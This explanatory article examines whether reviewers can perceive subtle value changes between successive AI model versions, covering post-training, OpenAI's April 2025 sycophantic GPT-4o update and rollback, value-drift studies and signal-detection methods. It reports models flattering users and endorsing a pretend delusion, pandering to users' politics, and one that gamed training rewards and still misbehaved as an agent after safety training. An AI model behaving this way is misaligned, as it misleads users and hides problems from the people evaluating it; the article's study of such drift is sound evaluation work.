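# Whether human reviewers can perceive subtle value differences between successive versions of an AI model

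## How a new model version is made and reviewed

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, which their developers replace every few weeks or months. Each new version may treat moral, political and personal questions a little differently from the last. For example, it may side with the user more readily in a family quarrel, or leave out a warning about a risky investment that the old version would have given.

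People review a new model version before its public release, but it is an open question whether they can perceive a small change in its values. Hardly any study has shown reviewers two successive versions and asked what had changed in the values the models expressed, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments on related tasks, tools that compare models automatically, and a few incidents that developers have described publicly. The most instructive incident took place at OpenAI in April 2025, and understanding it requires some knowledge of how versions are made and reviewed.

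### From raw text to a release

Training starts with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are random. Developers train it on large collections of text until it predicts well how a passage continues. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this stage pretraining and the resulting network a base model, which is generally not yet suitable for any practical use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes a base model as having "knowledge without behavior".

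Post-training shapes how the model behaves. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), humans or existing models write the company's examples. Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces responses to a prompt, a reward signal rates them, and training updates the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

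A program can rate a model's answer to a maths problem by checking it, but no such check exists for tact or moral advice, so developers rely on people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, developers collect human preferences, train a reward model to predict them, and then adjust the language model step by step towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Both methods depend heavily on whose preferences are collected. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the labelers in influential early work were a narrow, unrepresentative group and that the data were almost entirely in English.

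OpenAI combines many reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. A tendency to side with the user four per cent more often would result from this combination without anyone specifying it.

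A developer also has more than one possible successor to choose from, because training produces checkpoints (saved states of the weights) and different recipes produce different candidates. When updating GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI's staff often tested many minor adjustments separately and merged them into a single model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how engineers built many candidates for the April 2025 update, each with a slightly different recipe, and how OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The New York Times article is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

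### Differences that nobody chose

Because a model's behaviour results from a mix of influences, a change made for one purpose can affect other behaviour. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to improve the length of its answers. Less than a week later the company withdrew it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Joanne Jang, who headed model behaviour at OpenAI, said in a Reddit question session reported by VentureBeat (2025) that early efforts to reduce false statements had produced models that hedged compulsively.

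The unintended change that OpenAI has traced most fully was trivial. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. To train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage a playful style. A staff audit found that in 76.2% of the datasets, this reward scored answers containing the creature words above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Some of the model's own answers also became training examples for later models, which reinforced the pattern. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause, and it used the creature words more than its predecessor did.

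Habits that reflect values, such as a tendency to agree with users, can spread in a similar way to verbal tics. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis of sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's stance even when the facts or sound judgement are against it. People who compare answers sometimes favour the one that matches the user's premise, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn that agreement is good. According to the paper, reinforcement learning then increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers that the model gave before this training.

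Suppose 30 of every 100 answers to a question endorse a mistaken premise, but 5 of the 10 highest-scoring answers do. Training that favours high-scoring answers will push the rate above 30%. This can happen even if no rater wants flattery, because a slight bias across many small choices is enough, and none of those choices has to look wrong on its own.

### What each stage of review shows

As of spring 2025, OpenAI put a candidate model through four kinds of checks. One was offline evaluations, which ran the model on fixed sets of prompts and scored its answers for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Reviewers got scores only for qualities that someone had already thought to test.

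OpenAI's expert testers are experienced designers on its staff who know the Model Spec thoroughly and spend significant time talking with the candidate model. The company calls this a "vibe check". A tester can follow a hunch through a long conversation and react to behavior that has no category yet, so this is the only stage where a person might come across a change that no one anticipated. However, testers report impressions, which are hard to compare with a table of scores.

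OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch. In early 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block releases. For its most capable models and products with new risks, it also tested for severe dangers such as bioweapons and had people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red teaming. A model that had only become more likely to agree with its users could pass all these tests.

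The last check is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate and staff compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The result shows which version people favour, but not whether they noticed a change.

Ordinary users continue the review after release, mostly without knowing it. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was worsening. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, and users appeared not to notice some of the violations. Her method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which is a useful sanity check, but only on differences that people had already described in public.

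### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI later concluded that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

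The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who cite four employees, users preferred this candidate's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The candidate was known internally as HH. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its deployment process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

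Some expert testers, however, were uneasy about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these subjective doubts, even though every measurement favoured it. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users who had tried the model. In its release note of 25 April, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality but conceded that it "glazes too much", slang for heavy flattery, as The Decoder reported.

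Users noticed the problem without formal tests. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat described a more troubling example, in which ChatGPT praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it described the launch as "the wrong call".

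### Noticing, naming and judging

Reviewing a new model version involves noticing that it differs from its predecessor, identifying how it differs, and deciding whether the change is acceptable. These steps are easy to confuse. By OpenAI's account, some of its testers noticed a difference, but none of the hands-on testing explicitly flagged it as sycophancy. The people deciding whether the change was acceptable therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a feeling that no one had explained.

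Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account of the middle part. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH off, too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if colleagues used the word "sycophancy" among themselves but it never entered the formal test results, though that is a guess. If the team had already named the problem, its members perceived the change well, and the failure lay in how the company weighed what they said.

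On an optimistic reading, the episode is evidence that people can perceive a subtle change in a model's values. Skilled testers sensed something that the evaluation suite and the A/B test had both missed, and OpenAI says they were picking up on a blind spot in its metrics. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, argued that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

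The pessimistic reading of the same facts is that the testers' perception was of little use. A tester who reports that something feels off gives a manager nothing to act on. The report doesn't identify a behaviour to look up in the Model Spec, include a prompt that reproduces the fault, or help the manager tell a serious change from a matter of taste. Managers will usually give more weight to a measured gain in daily use. They may even be right to, if testers have that feeling about most updates.

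The main reason to be careful with this case is that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how reliable the testers' doubts were. The company didn't say how many testers took part, how many had doubts, or how often testers had voiced similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. It is also unclear whether the change was subtle. OpenAI expected a "fairly subtle" update, but users were mocking it within a weekend. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued at the time that the fuss arose because GPT-4o was so bad at sycophancy, and that skilful, harder-to-detect sycophancy was still to come. If he is right, the April update was an easy test of whether reviewers can notice such changes.

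Reviewers may, however, have missed a smaller shift toward sycophancy one update earlier. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI described it as more balanced. Yet Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. In its release note for the March update, OpenAI described a more intuitive and collaborative feel and clearer communication, but did not mention flattery. If reviewers did have doubts about GG, there is no public record of them.

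The A/B test doesn't show whether users could perceive a change in HH's values, because nobody asked them about it. They liked HH, but they may well have noticed its warmth and enjoyed it.

The case does show that the three acts can occur separately. In the goblin story, where the stakes were much lower, all three occurred. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT turned out to have risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. The users' complaint had been vague, but OpenAI could measure the change once the researcher had suggested specific words to count.

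### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI committed to approving model behaviour explicitly for each launch. It would treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight, add an opt-in "alpha" phase for interested users in some cases, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments. It would also test adherence to the Model Spec better, make sycophancy evaluations part of the deployment process, announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations. Later documents make it possible to check partly whether OpenAI kept these commitments.

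The commitment on sycophancy has the clearest record. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that staff scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On the offline evaluation, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor gpt-5-main scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on a random sample of responses, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These are the company's own figures, and the A/B results are preliminary. Good scores are to be expected on a quality the model was trained to improve, so they are little guide to problems that no one has yet identified. Some users noticed the change OpenAI intended but judged it differently, finding GPT-5 colder and feeling that they had lost a friend.

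OpenAI has also published more comparisons of neighbouring versions. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August 2025 with the update of 3 October and adds new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares that 2026 model with GPT-5.6 Sol. These documents report what OpenAI measured, but they don't show whether a tester's doubt can now stop a launch when no measurement supports it. That was the most important of the promises and is the hardest to verify from outside.

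The alpha phase is a partial match at best. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners on real use cases before release, but partners trying a product for their own work differ from volunteers who want to comment on its behavior.

OpenAI's release notes have become more specific. In August 2024 the company told users that it would like to explain exactly how a new GPT-4o differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. A March 2026 entry announces fewer teaser phrases at the end of GPT-5.3 Instant's answers, and a May 2026 entry describes GPT-5.5 Instant as easier to read and less given to bullet points. The promised known limitations are still mostly missing. A June 2025 update to the voice mode has a section on them, covering audio quality and stray sounds, and the o3-pro entry from the same month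 lists missing features, but the notes on the 2026 updates to the default Instant models include no limitations. Those notes also describe almost only tone, relevance and formatting, so readers can't learn from them whether the model has shifted on a moral question.

When OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, employees immediately noticed the model's metaphors about goblins and other creatures, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. This is an encouraging sign for hands-on testing, although the employees already knew to look for the word "goblin."

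## What counts as a value difference between two versions

OpenAI could measure the goblin habit because a program can count the word "goblin". A change in values is harder to measure, since a version that has become more sympathetic to immigration may not use any new phrases. A single answer won't reveal the change either, because the same version can answer the same question differently each time it is asked. Whether reviewers can perceive a value difference therefore depends on what counts as one.

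### Expressed values as proportions of answers

A workable definition comes from Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, a study of how values shift during post-training. It starts from value-laden questions, which call for a judgement and not only for facts. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is value-laden, while "What is the current immigration rate?" is not. An answer to a value-laden question supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral, and the model's expressed value on that topic is the average probability of each stance over many questions and answers:

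v(T, s) = E( p(s | x, y, T) )

Here T is the topic, x is a question about it, y is an answer the model gives, and s is one of the three stances. p(s | x, y, T) is the probability that the answer takes stance s, and E is the average over questions and answers. The definition does not describe what the model believes, if it believes anything.

To obtain the probabilities, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write five answers to each question and asked GPT-4o to label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They used GPT-4o's confidence in each label as the probability. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and reported 92% agreement with GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in about 93% of 25,000 cases.

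Drift magnitude is the change in one of these probabilities between two checkpoints:

M(s) = v′(T, s) − v(T, s)

where v is the earlier checkpoint's expressed value and v′ the later one's. The same subtraction works for two released versions. The table gives an invented example.

| Stance on immigration | Old version | New version | Drift magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
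| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Oppose | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Roughly five answers in every hundred have moved from neutral to supportive. (Many neutral answers could also each have become slightly warmer, which would lower the classifier's confidence in them and give the same averages.)

A reviewer reading individual answers would hardly notice this shift. If every question had these probabilities, an answer from the old version and one from the new version would take different stances 37.5% of the time, but two answers from the old version would already differ 34% of the time. Nearly all the disagreement between the versions would exist without any change in values, so detecting the shift takes far more answers than a reviewer normally reads.

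### The border with style, ability and refusal

Two versions can also differ in style (tone, length, order and formatting), ability (what they know and can work out), or refusal policy (which requests they decline).

Differences in ability can look like differences in values. Suppose the old version miscalculates the cost of a mortgage and recommends renting, while the new one calculates it correctly and recommends buying. The advice has changed, but both versions favour whichever option they calculate to be cheaper. A reviewer can check this by giving both versions the correct cost and seeing whether their recommendations still differ.

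A difference between two versions concerns values if, given the same facts, it would steer someone who relies on the answers towards a different choice, or treat some users differently from others. The stance measure approximates this test but gives a different result in some cases.

If a new version refuses the same requests as its predecessor but more warmly, only its style has changed. The instructions that Bhatia and colleagues gave GPT-4o class an answer that avoids a stance as neutral, so the measured drift is zero, as it should be. But the same rule would also miss a more serious change, such as a version that used to set out both sides of the abortion debate and now declines to discuss it, because both responses count as neutral. In a sample of 500 neutral conversations from one of the study's training datasets, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A change in which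 questions a version will discuss, or with whom, is a value difference even if the three probabilities stay the same.

The average can also stay the same when a new version agrees with users more often. Suppose half the people asking about a tax rise favour it and half oppose it, and the old version supports the rise in 30% of its answers to each group. The new version supports it in 50% of its answers to those in favour and 10% of its answers to those against. The average is still 30%, but the new version puts pleasing the user ahead of giving everyone the same view. This is a value difference that reviewers can see only by comparing answers across users.

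*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found a change of this kind between two versions of Grok, xAI's assistant. Scripted users revealed their political identity in small talk, asked about abortion, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. A language model scored each answer from 0, the most anti-abortion position, to 10. With refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72 in July, which makes the two versions look almost the same.

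Grok 3 seldom took a position until a user pressed it a second time, and then it agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 took positions from the first question. It gave strongly liberal users answers near the middle of the scale but still agreed with conservatives, averaging 3.58 with moderate conservatives and 0.83 with strong ones. The comparison uses 50 conversations per political identity and a single judge, and it can't show whether xAI intended the change. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations.

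The third case is a version that gives the same advice but lists the risks last. Someone who reads the whole answer gets the same recommendation and warnings, so this is mostly a difference in style. It becomes a value difference if the order is selective, for example if risks come last only for certain investments. The stance measure could wrongly show a difference here, because Bhatia and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes), or somewhat under 200 words. If a warning fell beyond that limit, GPT-4o would see the advice without it and might record a shift towards support, although only the order had changed.

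A version's values may change only in rare situations. A shift of 0.80 on one question in a hundred moves the average by 0.008. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* gives an idea of how small that is.

In a 2026 study, researchers sent identical prompts to Claude models two to four weeks apart, and the measured stance moved by up to 0.007 even though the model versions had not changed. A reviewer looking at the average would have no reason to suspect a change, even if it affected the highest-stakes questions.

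Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately produced such concentrated changes. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, but two of them, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, shifted clearly.

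One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The "rare situation" can therefore be one where reasoning is off, which a reviewer may never test. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately in small models, so the results show that hidden value shifts are possible, but not how often they occur in ordinary updates.

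### How far values move during post-training

Bhatia and colleagues used their measure to find out when a model acquires its expressed values. They selected 550 value-laden questions from 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They then trained Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models with 3 to 8 billion weights and put the questions to each checkpoint saved along the way.

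Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' values early in training, sometimes by a large amount. Training the 3-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15.

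Differences in the training data explain much of the contrast. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer could unintentionally change a model's expressed values by swapping one for the other.

For the next stage, preference training, the researchers compared direct preference optimization (DPO), its variant SimPO, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of RLHF that penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point. They concluded that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift", but their figures for one popular dataset, UltraFeedback, are less clear-cut. The table lists the change in the probability of a supportive answer.

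| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A rise of 0.27 means roughly 27 more supportive answers in every hundred. It is nearly twice the 0.15 that Bhatia and colleagues cite among their evidence that fine-tuning sets a model's values. SimPO's shift on immigration, the topic of the 0.15 figure, is also slightly larger at 0.18. The comparison is rough because the models had probably been fine-tuned on different data before this stage.

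DPO also caused some change despite its small numbers. On climate action, it raised the probability of an opposing answer by 0.10 while support hardly changed. The researchers also point out that drift times were low, but this means that most of the change came early in training, not that it was small. The table supports describing DPO's shifts as "smaller than the largest shifts from fine-tuning", but not as "minimal to no".

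The neutral share fell by between 0.05 and 0.24 in all nine combinations of topic and method. Many neutral answers in WildChat were refusals, so some of this drift may be refusals turning into answers, which would make it partly a change in refusal policy. The three stance probabilities aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

### Why choosing between answers says little about values

Bhatia and colleagues also measured the stances of the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. In most pairs the two answers expressed nearly the same values and differed mainly in length, tone and writing style.

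If two answers to a question about the death penalty are both cautiously neutral but one is better organised, a rater who picks the better organised one has expressed no view on the death penalty. Thousands of such choices would not show whether the rater could perceive a difference in values, because most of the pairs would contain hardly any difference.

Raters' choices can still change a model's values. Raters may prefer answers that sound direct and complete, and such answers may take a position more often than hedged ones. Training on that preference would then reduce neutrality even if no rater chose an answer for its political view. This is a guess, but it fits the fall in neutral answers. The fall could also come from a minority of pairs whose answers did differ in stance.

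To test whether the similarity of the paired answers had limited the drift, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a value and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. With the labels reversed, it raised opposition by 0.46. PPO still changed almost nothing, which the researchers attribute to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. So preference training can change values considerably, depending on the method and on whether the paired answers differ in values.

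Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mix of opinions directly. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built eleven training sets. One group's answers made up none of the first set, 10% of the second, and so on up to 100%. The team trained three base models on these sets along five paths, which combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO in different orders. They scored each model by how often it sided with the first group:

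agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matched the majority of group one and group two. A score of 0.5 means the model favours neither.

On questions covered in training, the models amplified the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the examples reflected one group's view, the models would tend to side with that group on more than 70% of the questions. They also leaned the same way on questions absent from training, though less strongly. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. The training paths that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least.

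DPO appears much more powerful here than in the UltraFeedback results, probably because Liu's training pairs set one group's answer against the other's, whereas the answers in most UltraFeedback pairs take the same stance.

Performance on eight general benchmarks did not change systematically with the mix of opinions, so a version could score the same as its predecessor on every ability test and still lean towards a different group. Established tests for social bias did not consistently track the changes either.

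Two versions can express much the same values in a normal test and still respond very differently to pressure, which the agreement score can miss. Liu and colleagues took models that had come to lean Democratic by different routes and told them to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican majority's answer. Along the two-stage paths, models that had leaned Democratic from the first stage switched 14% of their Democratic answers, while models that had been neutral after the first stage switched 39%.

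Values also passed from one model to another when the training data contained no explicit opinions. The team had models with opposite leanings answer maths problems and other ordinary tasks, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the leanings of the models that produced their training data, which is one way shifts could accumulate across releases.

### Measurements across released versions

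Both of these training studies used small open models under laboratory conditions. Measurements of released versions are closer to what a reviewer would face, but most test something related to values rather than stances on a topic.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applies one test to several product lines, using pairs of politically opposed prompts to score whether a model treats both sides with similar sentiment and helpfulness. GPT-5 averaged 64.7%, GPT-5.1 52.1% and GPT-5.2 43.0%, but the later GPT-5.5 rose to 57.2%. Claude Opus moved only from 48.3% to 51.8% between versions 4.6 and 4.7. Grok fell from 60.1% to 48.4% between 4.2 and 4.3, which fits Timoneda's finding that Grok 4.3 accommodates only one side. These scores measure even-handedness, and a model could treat both sides equally while its own position shifts between versions.

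*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined the characters that five generations of OpenAI models invented. Most kinds of stereotyping declined from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then often rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *The Moving Target* used trustworthiness benchmarks to compare three successive generations in each of four open model families. The average change between neighbouring generations was well above the study's reference level for no drift.

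Research on moral judgement is less consistent. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models drift further from a human baseline as they become more capable. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026), Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave moral vignettes to models on six platforms and found stable profiles, with a few exceptions. The two studies used different models and methods, so both may be right.

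A change between versions also has to exceed the variation a single version shows on repeated tests, which differs by model. In the repeat tests that produced the 0.007 figure, Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time when retested weeks later, while a GPT model retested after days gave the same answer 85.6% of the time. Kaplan reviewed studies of deployed models, including Naser's work tracing moral values across released versions of 14 models, and noted that none of them gives the smallest change it could have detected.

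### Whether answers to questions reflect conduct

Most of this evidence comes from asking models questions, and their answers may be a poor guide to how they behave in use. Timoneda cites a study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Questionnaire results also depend heavily on how the researcher asks. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching the Political Compass questionnaire from English to Spanish or French reversed 40% to 50% of the pairwise rankings of models.

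Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the objection more directly in 24 models. They asked the models which of two values mattered more in the abstract, then gave them dilemmas where they had to choose between actions that embodied those values. They ranked 16 values by each method and compared the rankings.

When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, how well their answers matched varied widely from model to model. The match improved considerably when models could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. But when models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained to rank.

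One reply to the objection is that values a model states firmly carry over to its choices in dilemmas, at least for some models and under some rules. Another reply is that comparing versions is easier than describing one version. If a questionnaire makes every model look two points further left than it is, the error cancels when a reviewer subtracts one version's score from another's. Kaplan makes the same argument about the biases of an AI judge, which cancel if they are the same before and after the change.

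The second reply only works if the error stays constant. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* suggests that it may not, because the bias from a question's format differs between generations of models. This bias was strongest in the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the newest models had almost no stance bias but substantial format bias. An apparent shift in values could therefore be a change in how a version responds to yes/no questions. Asking in several formats and languages, and counting a shift only if it appears in most of them, would reduce this risk. For the same reason, the open-ended answers that Bhatia and colleagues collected are a better basis than yes/no questions, and they are also closer to ordinary use.

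None of this helps much when a model acts on its own instead of just answering questions. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat on its training rewards and then misbehaved more generally. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its answers look sound in chat evaluations, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A reviewer comparing versions only by their answers would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

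## How small a difference raters can detect

Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have measured how much a weight, light or sound must change before a person notices. Their methods also suit pairs of answers from two model versions. These methods treat noticing a difference as a detection problem, in which a person tries to pick out a real signal from random variation and the experimenter measures how reliably they succeed.

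### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose reviewers say after each update whether the model's values have changed, and the developer sometimes secretly gives them the old version again as a control. Reviewer A reports a change after 60% of the real changes and 30% of the controls. Reviewer B reports one after 90% of the real changes and 70% of the controls. B catches more changes mainly because B says "changed" more often.

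Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a leaning towards one answer. Its measure of that ability is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real changes that a reviewer reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of controls that the reviewer wrongly reports as changes. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell a change from a control. Reviewer A has a d′ of 0.78 and reviewer B has a d′ of 0.76, so they are about equally good at detecting changes.

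OpenAI's testers detected a difference in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but their false alarm rate is not public, so their sensitivity is unknown.

A forced-choice test removes most of the bias by design. The reviewer sees one answer from each version and has to say which came from the new one. "Not sure" isn't allowed, so a reviewer who perceives nothing is right half the time. For a reviewer who doesn't favour either position,

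proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ reverses z and turns a distance back into a proportion. The theory assumes that each answer leaves an impression that varies randomly, and that the average impressions of the two versions lie d′ apart. The reviewer compares two impressions, each with its own random error, and together these errors are √2 times as large as one alone. A d′ of 0.2 gives about 56% correct answers, and a d′ of 1 gives about 76%.

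The just noticeable difference is the smallest difference that people detect at a stated success rate, usually 75%, which is halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) applies this measure to people judging which of two charts shows the stronger correlation. The threshold was lower when the correlations were already high.

The same reasoning applies to the invented example in which support for immigration rises from 10% to 15% of answers. If a reviewer sees one answer from each version, both answers are neutral 60% of the time. Even a reviewer who knew what had changed and never misread a stance would correctly pick the new version in only about 53% of pairs, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1. With 40 answers from each version, a reviewer who counted the supportive ones would pick the new version about three times in four.

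### When the difference is in the text but readers miss it

Readers can fail a forced-choice test because the texts hold too little information, or because they don't use the information that is there. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. They showed 3,824 people a short story and two correct answers to a question about it, one from a human and one from a GPT model. Each person made one choice, and some had to pick the AI's answer while others had to pick the human's.

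People distinguishing human answers from GPT-4's reached a d′ of 1.36 when looking for the AI and 1.10 when looking for the human. With GPT-5, d′ fell to 0.77 and 0.27, which correspond to roughly 65% and 55% correct because Zhao and colleagues leave the √2 out of their calculation. A simple statistical model that used 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors, separated the human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, so the text contained information that most readers missed. Readers still gave weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers but no longer distinguished GPT-5's.

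The smallest difference raters can detect depends on how the question is worded and who answers it. Asking people to pick the AI's answer is equivalent to asking them to pick the human's, yet the wording changed results by about ten percentage points against GPT-5. People who used chatbots more often were better at picking GPT-5's answers. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports a wider gap between raters, with non-experts performing close to chance at detecting AI-written articles while five experts were highly accurate.

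Telling human text from machine text is a different task from telling two versions of one model apart, and the 12 features mostly describe style. Readers in *M4GT-Bench* (2024) had a closer task, identifying which of several language models had written a text, and found it extremely difficult after seeing only five examples.

### Telling versions apart and preferring one

A discrimination test measures whether people can tell two things apart, and a preference test measures which one they like better. Food scientists use both. In the triangle test, a discrimination test that *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques* traces to quality checks on whiskey and beer, a taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. A taster who guesses has a one in three chance of being right. A brewer who has switched suppliers can use the test to learn whether drinkers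 would notice, regardless of which beer they prefer.

Raters can split evenly in a preference vote even if they can tell the two versions apart every time. Suppose the old version always opposes the death penalty, the new one always supports it, and raters choose the answer they agree with. If half the raters favour the death penalty, the vote will be 50/50, and a developer who looked only at the vote might conclude that nothing had changed. A lopsided vote does show that raters are responding to a difference between the versions, but that difference could be formatting rather than values.

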